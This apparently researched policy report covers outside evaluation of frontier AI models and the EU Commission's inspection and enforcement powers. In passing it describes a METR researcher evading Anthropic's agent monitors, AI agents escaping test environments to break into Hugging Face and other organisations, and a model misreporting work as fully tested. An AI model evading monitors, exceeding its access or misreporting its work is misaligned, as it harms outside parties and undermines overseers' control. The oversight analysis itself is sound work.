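- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports since its release that the model had automated any major field. If METR had published only its verdict, readers would have learned that it agreed with Anthropic but not that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the conclusion. That could matter a lot for a stronger model, if Anthropic used the same kind of survey and there was no longer reassuring outside evidence.

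METR's access evidently mattered, because it received non-public material, and a reader of the public report would have had little chance of finding the miscounted answer. METR also published its disagreement in full. After Anthropic prepared changes to the text, METR released a second review to cover them. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

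By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for about three months, so the review came too late to influence the release. Part of METR's reassurance also depended on the release, because outsiders could not have reported on an unreleased model. A review before release would have had to rely more on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

Anthropic's next reports don't automatically get an external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request one for the August 2026 risk report. It had not done so when the report came out, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

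METR has also tested claims about safety inside a company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard, but this conclusion depends on the models continuing to write down their plans.

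### Who gets tested, and on what terms

The two companies in these cases cooperate with outsiders more than most. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, using their published documents and survey answers. Five reported outside tests of a recent model. A dash means the comparison gives no figure or rule.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Subjects | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Evaluators' right to publish |
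|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Deception, self-preservation, awareness of being tested | Early version of the model | – | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Biology, chemistry, cyber, deception, autonomy, safeguards | Version not trained to refuse | 2–3 weeks | After company review; freely for tests of the released model |
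| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, autonomy, societal risk | Safety filters off | 3–5 weeks | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | – | Version not trained to refuse | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | General safety, scheming, cyber | Version not trained to refuse | – | Freely after release |

The comparison mentions no outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. That isn't proof that nobody outside tested them.

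The table shows each company's best terms, which may have applied to only one evaluator. If a company gave one team five weeks of access and another team a version without refusals, its row would show both. xAI reported the longest access but didn't give the evaluators' names or subjects, so an outsider can't judge whether they were competent or independent.

Harmful manipulation is the least clearly covered in the comparison of the four risks on the Code's fixed list. Google's testers looked at societal risk and one of OpenAI's looked at psychosocial harms, but no evaluator lists large-scale manipulation as its subject. The listed evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cover biological or cyber risks either.

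The companies also controlled much of what reached the public. Google's experts rated how severe the outside testers' findings were and wrote the internal reports. OpenAI had the final say on which findings appeared in its system cards. Outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside OpenAI, while xAI and Z.ai reported that outside tests of their models finished before broad internal use.

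Outside testing continued in 2026, often by the same few evaluators. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an older simulation of a weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to do so. Astra's success on a harder network was easier to interpret because the institute had tested these earlier models in comparable ways.

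METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on AI agents that companies use internally. The 2025 comparison had found no outside tests for Meta's model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with the same kind of statement on redactions as its investigation at OpenAI.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and published its findings 22 days after the model came out, by which time anyone could have downloaded the model's weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and its results on safeguards and security as mixed.

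### Did any company change course?

Outsiders can show that a check changed a company's decision only if they know what the company planned before it saw the findings and what it did afterwards. Companies rarely publish both.

The clearest changes so far are to evidence and documents. OpenAI supplied about a thousand more transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps, which led them to significantly expand and revise their report. Their work also informed OpenAI's own analysis of the breach. Anthropic revised its argument about automated research while METR was reviewing it. These changes make it easier for others to judge the companies, but neither company is known to have withdrawn or restricted a model as a result.

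Outside tests contributed to a decision about GPT-5. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considered outside evaluators' results together with the company's own. The group concluded that GPT-5 Thinking had reached the "High" risk level and needed adequate safeguards before release. Outside testers then tried to break those safeguards. But the public account doesn't separate the outside evaluators' results from OpenAI's, so the company might have made the same decision on its own tests alone.

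In other cases, the outside check did not evidently prompt the provider's decision. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical before the UK institute published, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 before METR reviewed its argument about automated research. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models after the Hugging Face breach to strengthen its safeguards. The breach is enough to explain the slowdown, and the agreement with the outside researchers excluded OpenAI's fixes from their investigation.

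None of these published cases shows a company cancelling or postponing a release because of an outside finding. Outside checks may still have more influence than these cases suggest. A company that expects the UK institute to test its model has a reason to fix obvious problems first, and the public would never hear about them. Evaluators can also privately persuade a company to make changes.

Outside evaluators can't compel a company to act on their findings. In the company policies that the Future of Life Institute compared in 2025, executives or internal bodies decided whether to release a model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needed an outside evaluator's consent. At OpenAI, the leadership could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee could then overrule the leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy decided together,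 before the matter went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

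## What can the European Commission inspect and enforce?

A hired evaluator depends on the provider's cooperation, but the European Commission has the legal power to demand documents and access to a model, require changes, and fine a company that refuses. It has held these powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. As far as is publicly known, it has used only the mildest of them.

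| Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Several rounds since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through appointed experts | None |
| 93 | Require corrective measures, up to taking the model off the market | None |
| 101 | Fine the provider | None |

### From questions to fines

Information requests under Article 91 are quick and need few staff. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing one is itself grounds for a fine. But the answers come from the company under examination. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a similar problem in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves,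 so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The AI Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if an information request has not produced enough to judge. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without requesting information first, but only for models with systemic risk. For example, it can go straight to testing if it doubts a claim that a frontier model can't carry out a cyberattack unaided, but it has to request information first if it doubts that a smaller model's documentation is complete.

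The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model on either ground. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access. The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can require corrective measures under Article 93. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This is probably faster than a contested order, but the result depends on what the provider is willing to offer.

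The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its annual revenue.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fines. The Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each official step, such as an information request, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission can ask questions or test a model without opening proceedings,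 so it may be examining a provider even when there is no formal investigation.

### Access to everything employees can reach

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which software sends queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Providers could have argued at length about what else that covers. The implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, makes such arguments harder by listing what the Commission may demand:

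- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- internal access, including the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The list is not exhaustive, and it covers access at least as deep as the highest of the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for hired evaluators. The Commission can therefore demand white-box access, which they had not seen any company grant to outside evaluators of a closed model. The comparison with employees also helps in practice, because a provider can hardly call a tool unworkable if its own staff use it every day.

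The Commission can set minimum requirements for response time and for the volume of queries the model must handle. Without them, even deep access could be too slow to be of much use. At 100 queries a day, it would take 300 days to run the 30,000 queries that give a good chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 queries.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Like the Code's rule for hired evaluators, this keeps the test questions from the provider. However, a model could still recognise that it is being tested, and the Commission still needs a way to confirm that the logging is off.

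Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could object if the Commission asked for model weights to answer a question that ordinary queries would settle. The European Commission's regulation does not specify where the weights would be examined. If the Commission took a copy, it would need security as good as the provider's. Each access decision must set out the technical means and conditions, so the Commission could avoid this need by specifying tests on the provider's servers or in a secure enclave.

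The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

This power could be hard to use before a release because the AI Office may not receive the Model Report until the day of release. Unless the Office has learned of the danger some other way, it will probably be unable to act until the model is in use.

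### Which experts the Commission can appoint

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, keep a standing list, use EU procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and contracts with the provider under test or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria cover ties to competitors, which the Code's definition of independence for hired evaluators does not mention.

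For example, under the 12-month look-back, if an expert finished a consulting contract with OpenAI six months ago, the Commission has to take the contract into account but can still appoint the expert to help test an Anthropic model. A provider may object to an appointment, but the objection alone justifies ending the appointment only if the evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

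The Future of Life Institute considered the draft of these rules too weak. In its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years. But he also recognised that few people can evaluate frontier models and that many of them have worked for a provider, so he proposed letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028, with strict exclusions afterwards.

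The Institute supported the draft's broad access powers, the rule on logging and the interim measures, all of which are in the final text. Its requests for changes had less success:

| Request in April 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ties to any provider during the appointment | Experts must remain independent throughout |
| From August 2028, exclude experts with a conflict of interest in the past 12 months | No automatic exclusion |
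| Public declarations of interests over three years | Declaration required, but no fixed period and no duty to publish |
| No job with a provider for 12 months afterwards | Not included |
| Commission must remove experts who lose their independence | Commission may remove them |
| Interim measures also after proceedings open, and expressly for models already on the market | Not included |
| Confidentiality by default for companies that complain about a provider | No explicit rule |
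| Grounds and maximum amounts for periodic penalties | Mentioned but not defined |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for civil society to submit evidence | Not included |
| Evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk | No rule on duration |
| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not named, though employee-level access could cover both |

The changes on declarations and removal may have had other causes, since the Institute's response doesn't show what else persuaded the Commission.

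The lack of a rule on experts' later jobs is a weakness, because a review of past contracts won't reveal that an expert hopes to work for a provider. The declaration of interest covers anything that others could reasonably see as compromising, which should include current job talks but can't include an offer made after the evaluation.

The lack of defined periodic penalties matters if a provider keeps refusing access. A company can pay a single fine and still keep its model closed, but daily penalties grow until it complies. Uuk notes that the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets do have explicit rules on such penalties.

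### The scientific panel and its warnings

The AI Office can learn of a dangerous model from its own staff or from the scientific panel, which can send it a qualified alert under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

The Commission chooses up to 60 panel members through an open call. They serve renewable two-year terms. EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway each get one to three members if suitable candidates apply, and at least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of these countries. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their declarations of interest are public.

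The first panel has the full 60 members, according to the European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026). Most members work at universities, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

Any member of the scientific panel can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but members can't inspect a model or demand a company's documents. To ask the Commission to request documents, the member leading the task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it finds that it is, the Commission may send the request to the provider. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task can see the reply.

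Issuing the alert requires 31 votes, a majority of the whole panel. Many of those voting may have to rely on a few colleagues' account of confidential evidence. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requested, so they would have to prepare an alert on their own initiative without pay.

Once the AI Office has a complete alert from the scientific panel, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It must inform the AI Board before it acts. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The AI Office may also close an alert without taking any measures. The European Commission's regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for doing so, though it must give reasons when it turns down the panel's request for information.

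There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, models that are harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. News reports link the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic to those companies' security incidents and don't mention an alert. The panel could have issued one without the public knowing, because the rules don't list alerts among the documents it must publish.

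### Enforcement since August

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the scientific panel in October that they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The topics included security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office's questions and the providers' replies are not public.

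A more specific inquiry followed the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

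In November the Commission asked both companies follow-up questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk's newsletter, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced that they had opened. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation would start the process that can end in a fine. It wouldn't by itself give the Commission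 more access, because the Commission can already demand access without one.

Staffing may limit the Commission more than its legal powers do. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly earlier count of 40 people working on AI safety, out of 140 in the AI Office. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

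For comparison, three outside researchers needed six days with the transcripts to answer a narrow set of questions about the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office has to supervise every provider across all four of the Code's fixed risks. Appointed experts can help with testing, but the Office's own staff still have to frame the questions, judge the results and defend any decision in court. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

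Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has criticised the slow start, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But the Commission has had full powers for only four months, and careful preparation makes sense if the first case is likely to end up in court.

### Does the Act cover models that a company is still testing?

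The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic depend on whether the Act covers the companies' incidents, which happened during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act therefore does not apply to these incidents. The New York Times also called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for enforcement, according to Uuk's October newsletter.

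People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that, despite the exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before release, so the Act applies to unreleased models in at least some cases.

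The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real systems, but OpenAI had meant to keep them in a closed environment. OpenAI could argue that "real-world testing" means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so an accident doesn't count.

How far the exemption goes may depend on the details of each case. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, work with that model would be hard to describe as testing before release. The exemption is a much stronger defence for the research model.

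The Commission's safest approach is probably to examine how the company manages risk for the models it has released. An escape from a test environment is evidence about the company's security and its ability to foresee what its agents will do. Both affect released models, especially if the same teams and safeguards are involved. The Commission then wouldn't have to claim authority over every experiment, but it might not get access to the deactivated research model.

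A broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap, because an agent can harm outsiders long before its model is released. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Similar incidents have occurred at three of the leading developers, so such harm is no longer unlikely. A very narrow reading, however, could subject early experiments to rules that legislators wrote for products.

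An agent that writes a company's software every day is doing ordinary work, which doesn't fit easily under "research, testing and development". But most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, so a company that kept its strongest model for internal use could argue that it owes the Commission no risk assessment for that model.

### Findings that stay with the Commission

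Under its implementing regulation, the Commission doesn't have to publish the results of an evaluation or announce that one took place. A provider facing a fine can see the case file, with some limits to protect confidential information, but the regulation gives the public no such right. If the AI Office tests a model and takes no further action, outsiders may never learn whether it found the model safe, lacked the evidence to act, or ran out of time.

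Some secrecy is necessary because a full report could contain trade secrets or a working method for a cyberattack, and companies may answer questions more openly if they expect their answers to stay confidential. The Future of Life Institute therefore asked for summaries with sensitive details removed. Publication is possible, since the UK's AI Security Institute already publishes findings about named models, including the flaws in its own tests.

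Without summaries, the European Parliament, journalists and researchers can't easily judge whether the Commission uses its powers well, and other evaluators can't learn from its methods or check its conclusions. The Commission's regulation also gives outside researchers and civil society groups no formal way to submit evidence during proceedings. The only complainants the Commission must hear before closing a case are companies that build on the provider's model and whose complaint led to the proceedings.

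## What must be made public, and what stays confidential?

The AI Office learns much more about a model's risks than the public does. Of the documents below, the training-data summary is the only one that providers must always publish. It is also the least useful for checking a risk claim, because it describes where the data came from rather than what the model can do.

| Document | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
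|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | On request | A separate, shorter set of information | Nothing required |
| Training-data summary | Public version | Public version | Full summary |
| Framework | Unredacted, within five business days of approval | Public version | Summary, under conditions |
| Model Report | Full report by release, or an interim version first | Public version | Summary, under conditions |
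| External evaluation report | With the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow | Public version, if any | Only if someone chooses to publish it |
| Serious incident report | First report within two to 15 days | Nothing required | Nothing required |

National authorities can also request the technical documentation, and they receive incident reports where applicable. The first two documents come from Article 53. The Framework, the Model Report and the evaluators' reports exist in this form only under the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents under Article 55, but the Code doesn't oblige it to publish anything about its risk assessment.

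Companies that build on a model learn what it can do and how to integrate it. They have no right to the provider's estimate of its risks, or to reports of incidents involving the same model in someone else's product.

### The Code's duty to publish

Measure 10.2 of the Code's safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, and of later updates, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The provider is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. The stronger case is for publishing, because outside researchers can find errors the AI Office misses and so help with assessment. The Code supports this reading, since signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A provider could still argue that the AI Office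 already has the full report and that publication would add nothing.

A provider may remove material either to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The Code's glossary doesn't define "sensitive commercial information", but the term clearly covers a training method that competitors would like to copy. A provider might also try to apply it to a poor safety score because the score could drive customers away, but the same reasoning would let it withhold almost any bad news.

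The summary of a Model Report must include "high-level descriptions" of the assessment's results and of the safeguards. The measure doesn't mention test scores, model versions or the names of evaluators, and it sets no deadline. A provider could write that it had tested the model for biological risk, found some helpful abilities and added filters that made the risk acceptable. That might well satisfy the measure, but readers couldn't check any of it. The provider also doesn't have to mark what it removed. Very large online platforms, by contrast, must publish their audit reports under the Digital Services Act.

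A provider is exempt from publishing a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model, and a summary of its Framework if all its models qualify as similarly safe. If no summary appears, outsiders can't tell whether the provider relied on this exemption, judged publication unnecessary or broke its commitment.

### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying it to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work. The article protects trade secrets and other intellectual property, including source code. It also protects inspections, investigations and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. The Code's recitals confirm that the article covers what signatories send to the AI Office. Officials may request only data they strictly need, and must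 store it securely and later delete it.

Article 78 restricts the officials who receive a Model Report, not the provider that wrote it. The provider can therefore publish its full report, and it can't cite the article as a reason for refusing.

The confidentiality rules do not protect trade secrets where EU trade secrets law allows disclosure, for instance to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. They also allow the Commission to share information with other authorities and issue warnings. For example, if the AI Office found that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it could warn the public without releasing the evidence.

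### Asking the Commission for documents

A citizen or journalist can also request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. It covers documents the Commission received from companies as well as those it wrote. EU citizens, EU residents and organisations with a registered office in the EU can apply without giving a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. If the Commission refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

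The right covers only documents the Commission holds. If the AI Office has never asked for a model's technical documentation, the Commission has none to release. The Code lets providers give the Office "access" to a Model Report through a secure channel. If officials can only view the report on the provider's own system, the Commission might argue that it doesn't hold a copy.

The two most relevant exceptions require the Commission to refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A further exception, for public security, has no such override, and the Commission could use it to withhold details of cyberattacks or pathogens. If only parts of a document fall under an exception, the Commission must release the rest. It normally consults the company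 first, but the company cannot veto disclosure.

The investigation exception could block most requests for documents about enforcement. EU courts allow the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents, such as its merger and state aid files, are confidential without examining each one. If the courts accept the same presumption for AI Act investigations, a request for OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly fail while the inquiry is open. Once the inquiry closes, the investigation exception is much weaker, but the Commission can still refuse access to protect commercial interests.

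Court rulings in other fields have favoured both disclosure and confidentiality. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a clinical study report over the objections of the drug company PTC Therapeutics. A company has to explain specifically how disclosure would harm it, and PTC had not done so. The ruling is encouraging for anyone seeking AI safety test results, but the medicines agency supported disclosure and the Commission may not.

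The case of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on automated lie detection at borders, is less encouraging. Patrick Breyer, later a member of the European Parliament, asked an EU research agency for the project's documents. In 2021 the General Court found that the agency had withheld too much general material on ethics and law. But it accepted that commercial interests justified withholding information about the project's own technology, and Breyer lost his appeal in 2023.

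A journalist who requests a complete Model Report will therefore probably receive a refusal or a heavily redacted copy. A narrower request, such as for the names of the external evaluators or the page on which a provider relies on the exemption for similarly safe models, has a better chance because that information would give a competitor little to copy. To invoke the public interest, the applicant needs a specific reason. An incident involving a risk that the provider's public summary left out would be a stronger reason than a general wish for transparency.

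### What a reader needs to check a risk claim

Suppose a company publishes this result: its model scored 40% on a test of virology skills, below the company's danger threshold of 50%. The claim looks precise, but a reader needs six more pieces of information to judge it:

- the exact version of the model, because a version trained to refuse may score low without lacking the knowledge;
- the number of questions and the uncertainty (with 100 questions, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 50%, which extends to the threshold);
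- how hard the testers tried, including the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts they used;
- when the company set the threshold, and whether it has changed it since;
- who ran the test, with what access, for what payment and with what right to publish;
- what the company removed from the published account, and why.

Several voluntary standards call for this information. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers how testers built and scored a test, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how well humans do on the same tasks. Audit cards, also proposed in 2025, describe who the auditors are, what they examined, what access and resources they had, and how others can review their work.

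Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote the guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* for an international network of public AI safety institutes. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose, method, model version and settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better.

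Under the guidance, evaluators should withhold dangerous test material, working attacks, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. They can still describe how they built and checked a secret dataset, and add invented examples. ISED separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the flaws. Readers can accept missing details as long as the evaluator discloses what kind they are.

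The institutes have not settled on a common reporting template. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network, including the EU, agreed at a 2025 meeting that reports should describe each evaluation separately, include uncertainty estimates, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a template should be, so a company can follow the agreed principles and still decide much of what readers see.

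### The public documents for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has signed the Code and publishes more than most developers, so it is a demanding but fair test case for what outsiders can check. On 9 June 2026 it released two configurations of one model. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes both in about 320 pages, far more than the Code requires of a public summary.

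| Anthropic's claim | Published evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 adds no hacking ability beyond the older Opus 4.8 | Safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on one benchmark | Largely, with the public product |
| Mythos 5 reproduces 83.8% of the known flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | Only with access to Mythos 5 |
| Breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult | Results of a bug bounty and interim findings from AISI | Partly |
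| Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold for novel biological weapons | Small expert exercises and scores on secret test data | Only the reasoning |
| AI has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress | A trend line, work examples and mostly unpublished measures | Only the reasoning |

Even for the public product, it can be hard to know which model is answering. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Developers' requests are blocked by default, with a reason given, but developers can turn on the fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the new model or a lesser one. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so an outsider's score there may reflect Opus's performance as much as Fable's.

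The mixture also matters for claims about behaviour. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. But Fable's users sometimes get answers from Opus, as Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the system card.

One safeguard, which was even harder to observe, originally made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier AI. On 10 June, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the card's passage about this safeguard. The next day, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that such requests go to an Opus model, and recorded the change in the card's changelog. The timing suggests that outside criticism contributed to the change, which it could do only because Anthropic had published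 the passage.

Readers can work out a result's uncertainty if they know the number of tasks or attempts. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so Mythos 5's 83.8% isn't clearly better than the 83.1% of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic rightly calls the two comparable. In AISI's much smaller test on a simulated company network, Mythos 5 succeeded in six of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%.

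Anthropic defines its biological weapons threshold in words, and no score determines whether a model has crossed it. A model crosses the threshold if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross it, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

Its strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. Anthropic infers that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five by chance. All six teams used the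 model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

A reader can make these criticisms because Anthropic published the number of teams and the result. It understandably left the plans and the graders' scores out of the card. The crop exercise used the final Mythos 5, but the experts who tested the model on planning weapons attacks used an earlier snapshot without refusal training. Anthropic expected the snapshot's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but didn't compare the two directly.

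The claim about AI research is harder to check. Anthropic used to rely on automated tests that could rule out dangerous ability if the model failed them. Mythos 5 exceeds the human thresholds on all but one of these tests, so they no longer support a low rating. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model, the trend in its abilities, and internal measures of productivity. It publishes only some of those measures, citing competition. It also gives examples of mistakes the model made in 886 everyday uses, such as reporting work as fully tested when it wasn't. These examples show that the model is unreliable, but not how much faster the company works with it.

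Published numbers can also be wrong for reasons readers cannot see. In one of these tests, the model has to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic found that the test had run on different processors at different times. On fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's result rose from 42 to 61 times the original speed. Anthropic also corrected an older card, which had listed 16.53 for Sonnet 4.6 when the original analysis gave 22.33. An attentive reader might have caught that mistake, since 16.53 was the published score for Opus 4.5.

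The outside evaluators' own words are among the most useful parts of the card. In its summary, Anthropic describes METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion on AI research. In the extract, METR agrees that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. But METR had used 38 difficult software tasks and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It wanted more time, tests and information to be more confident. The extract doesn't include how many days METR had or whether anyone paid it.

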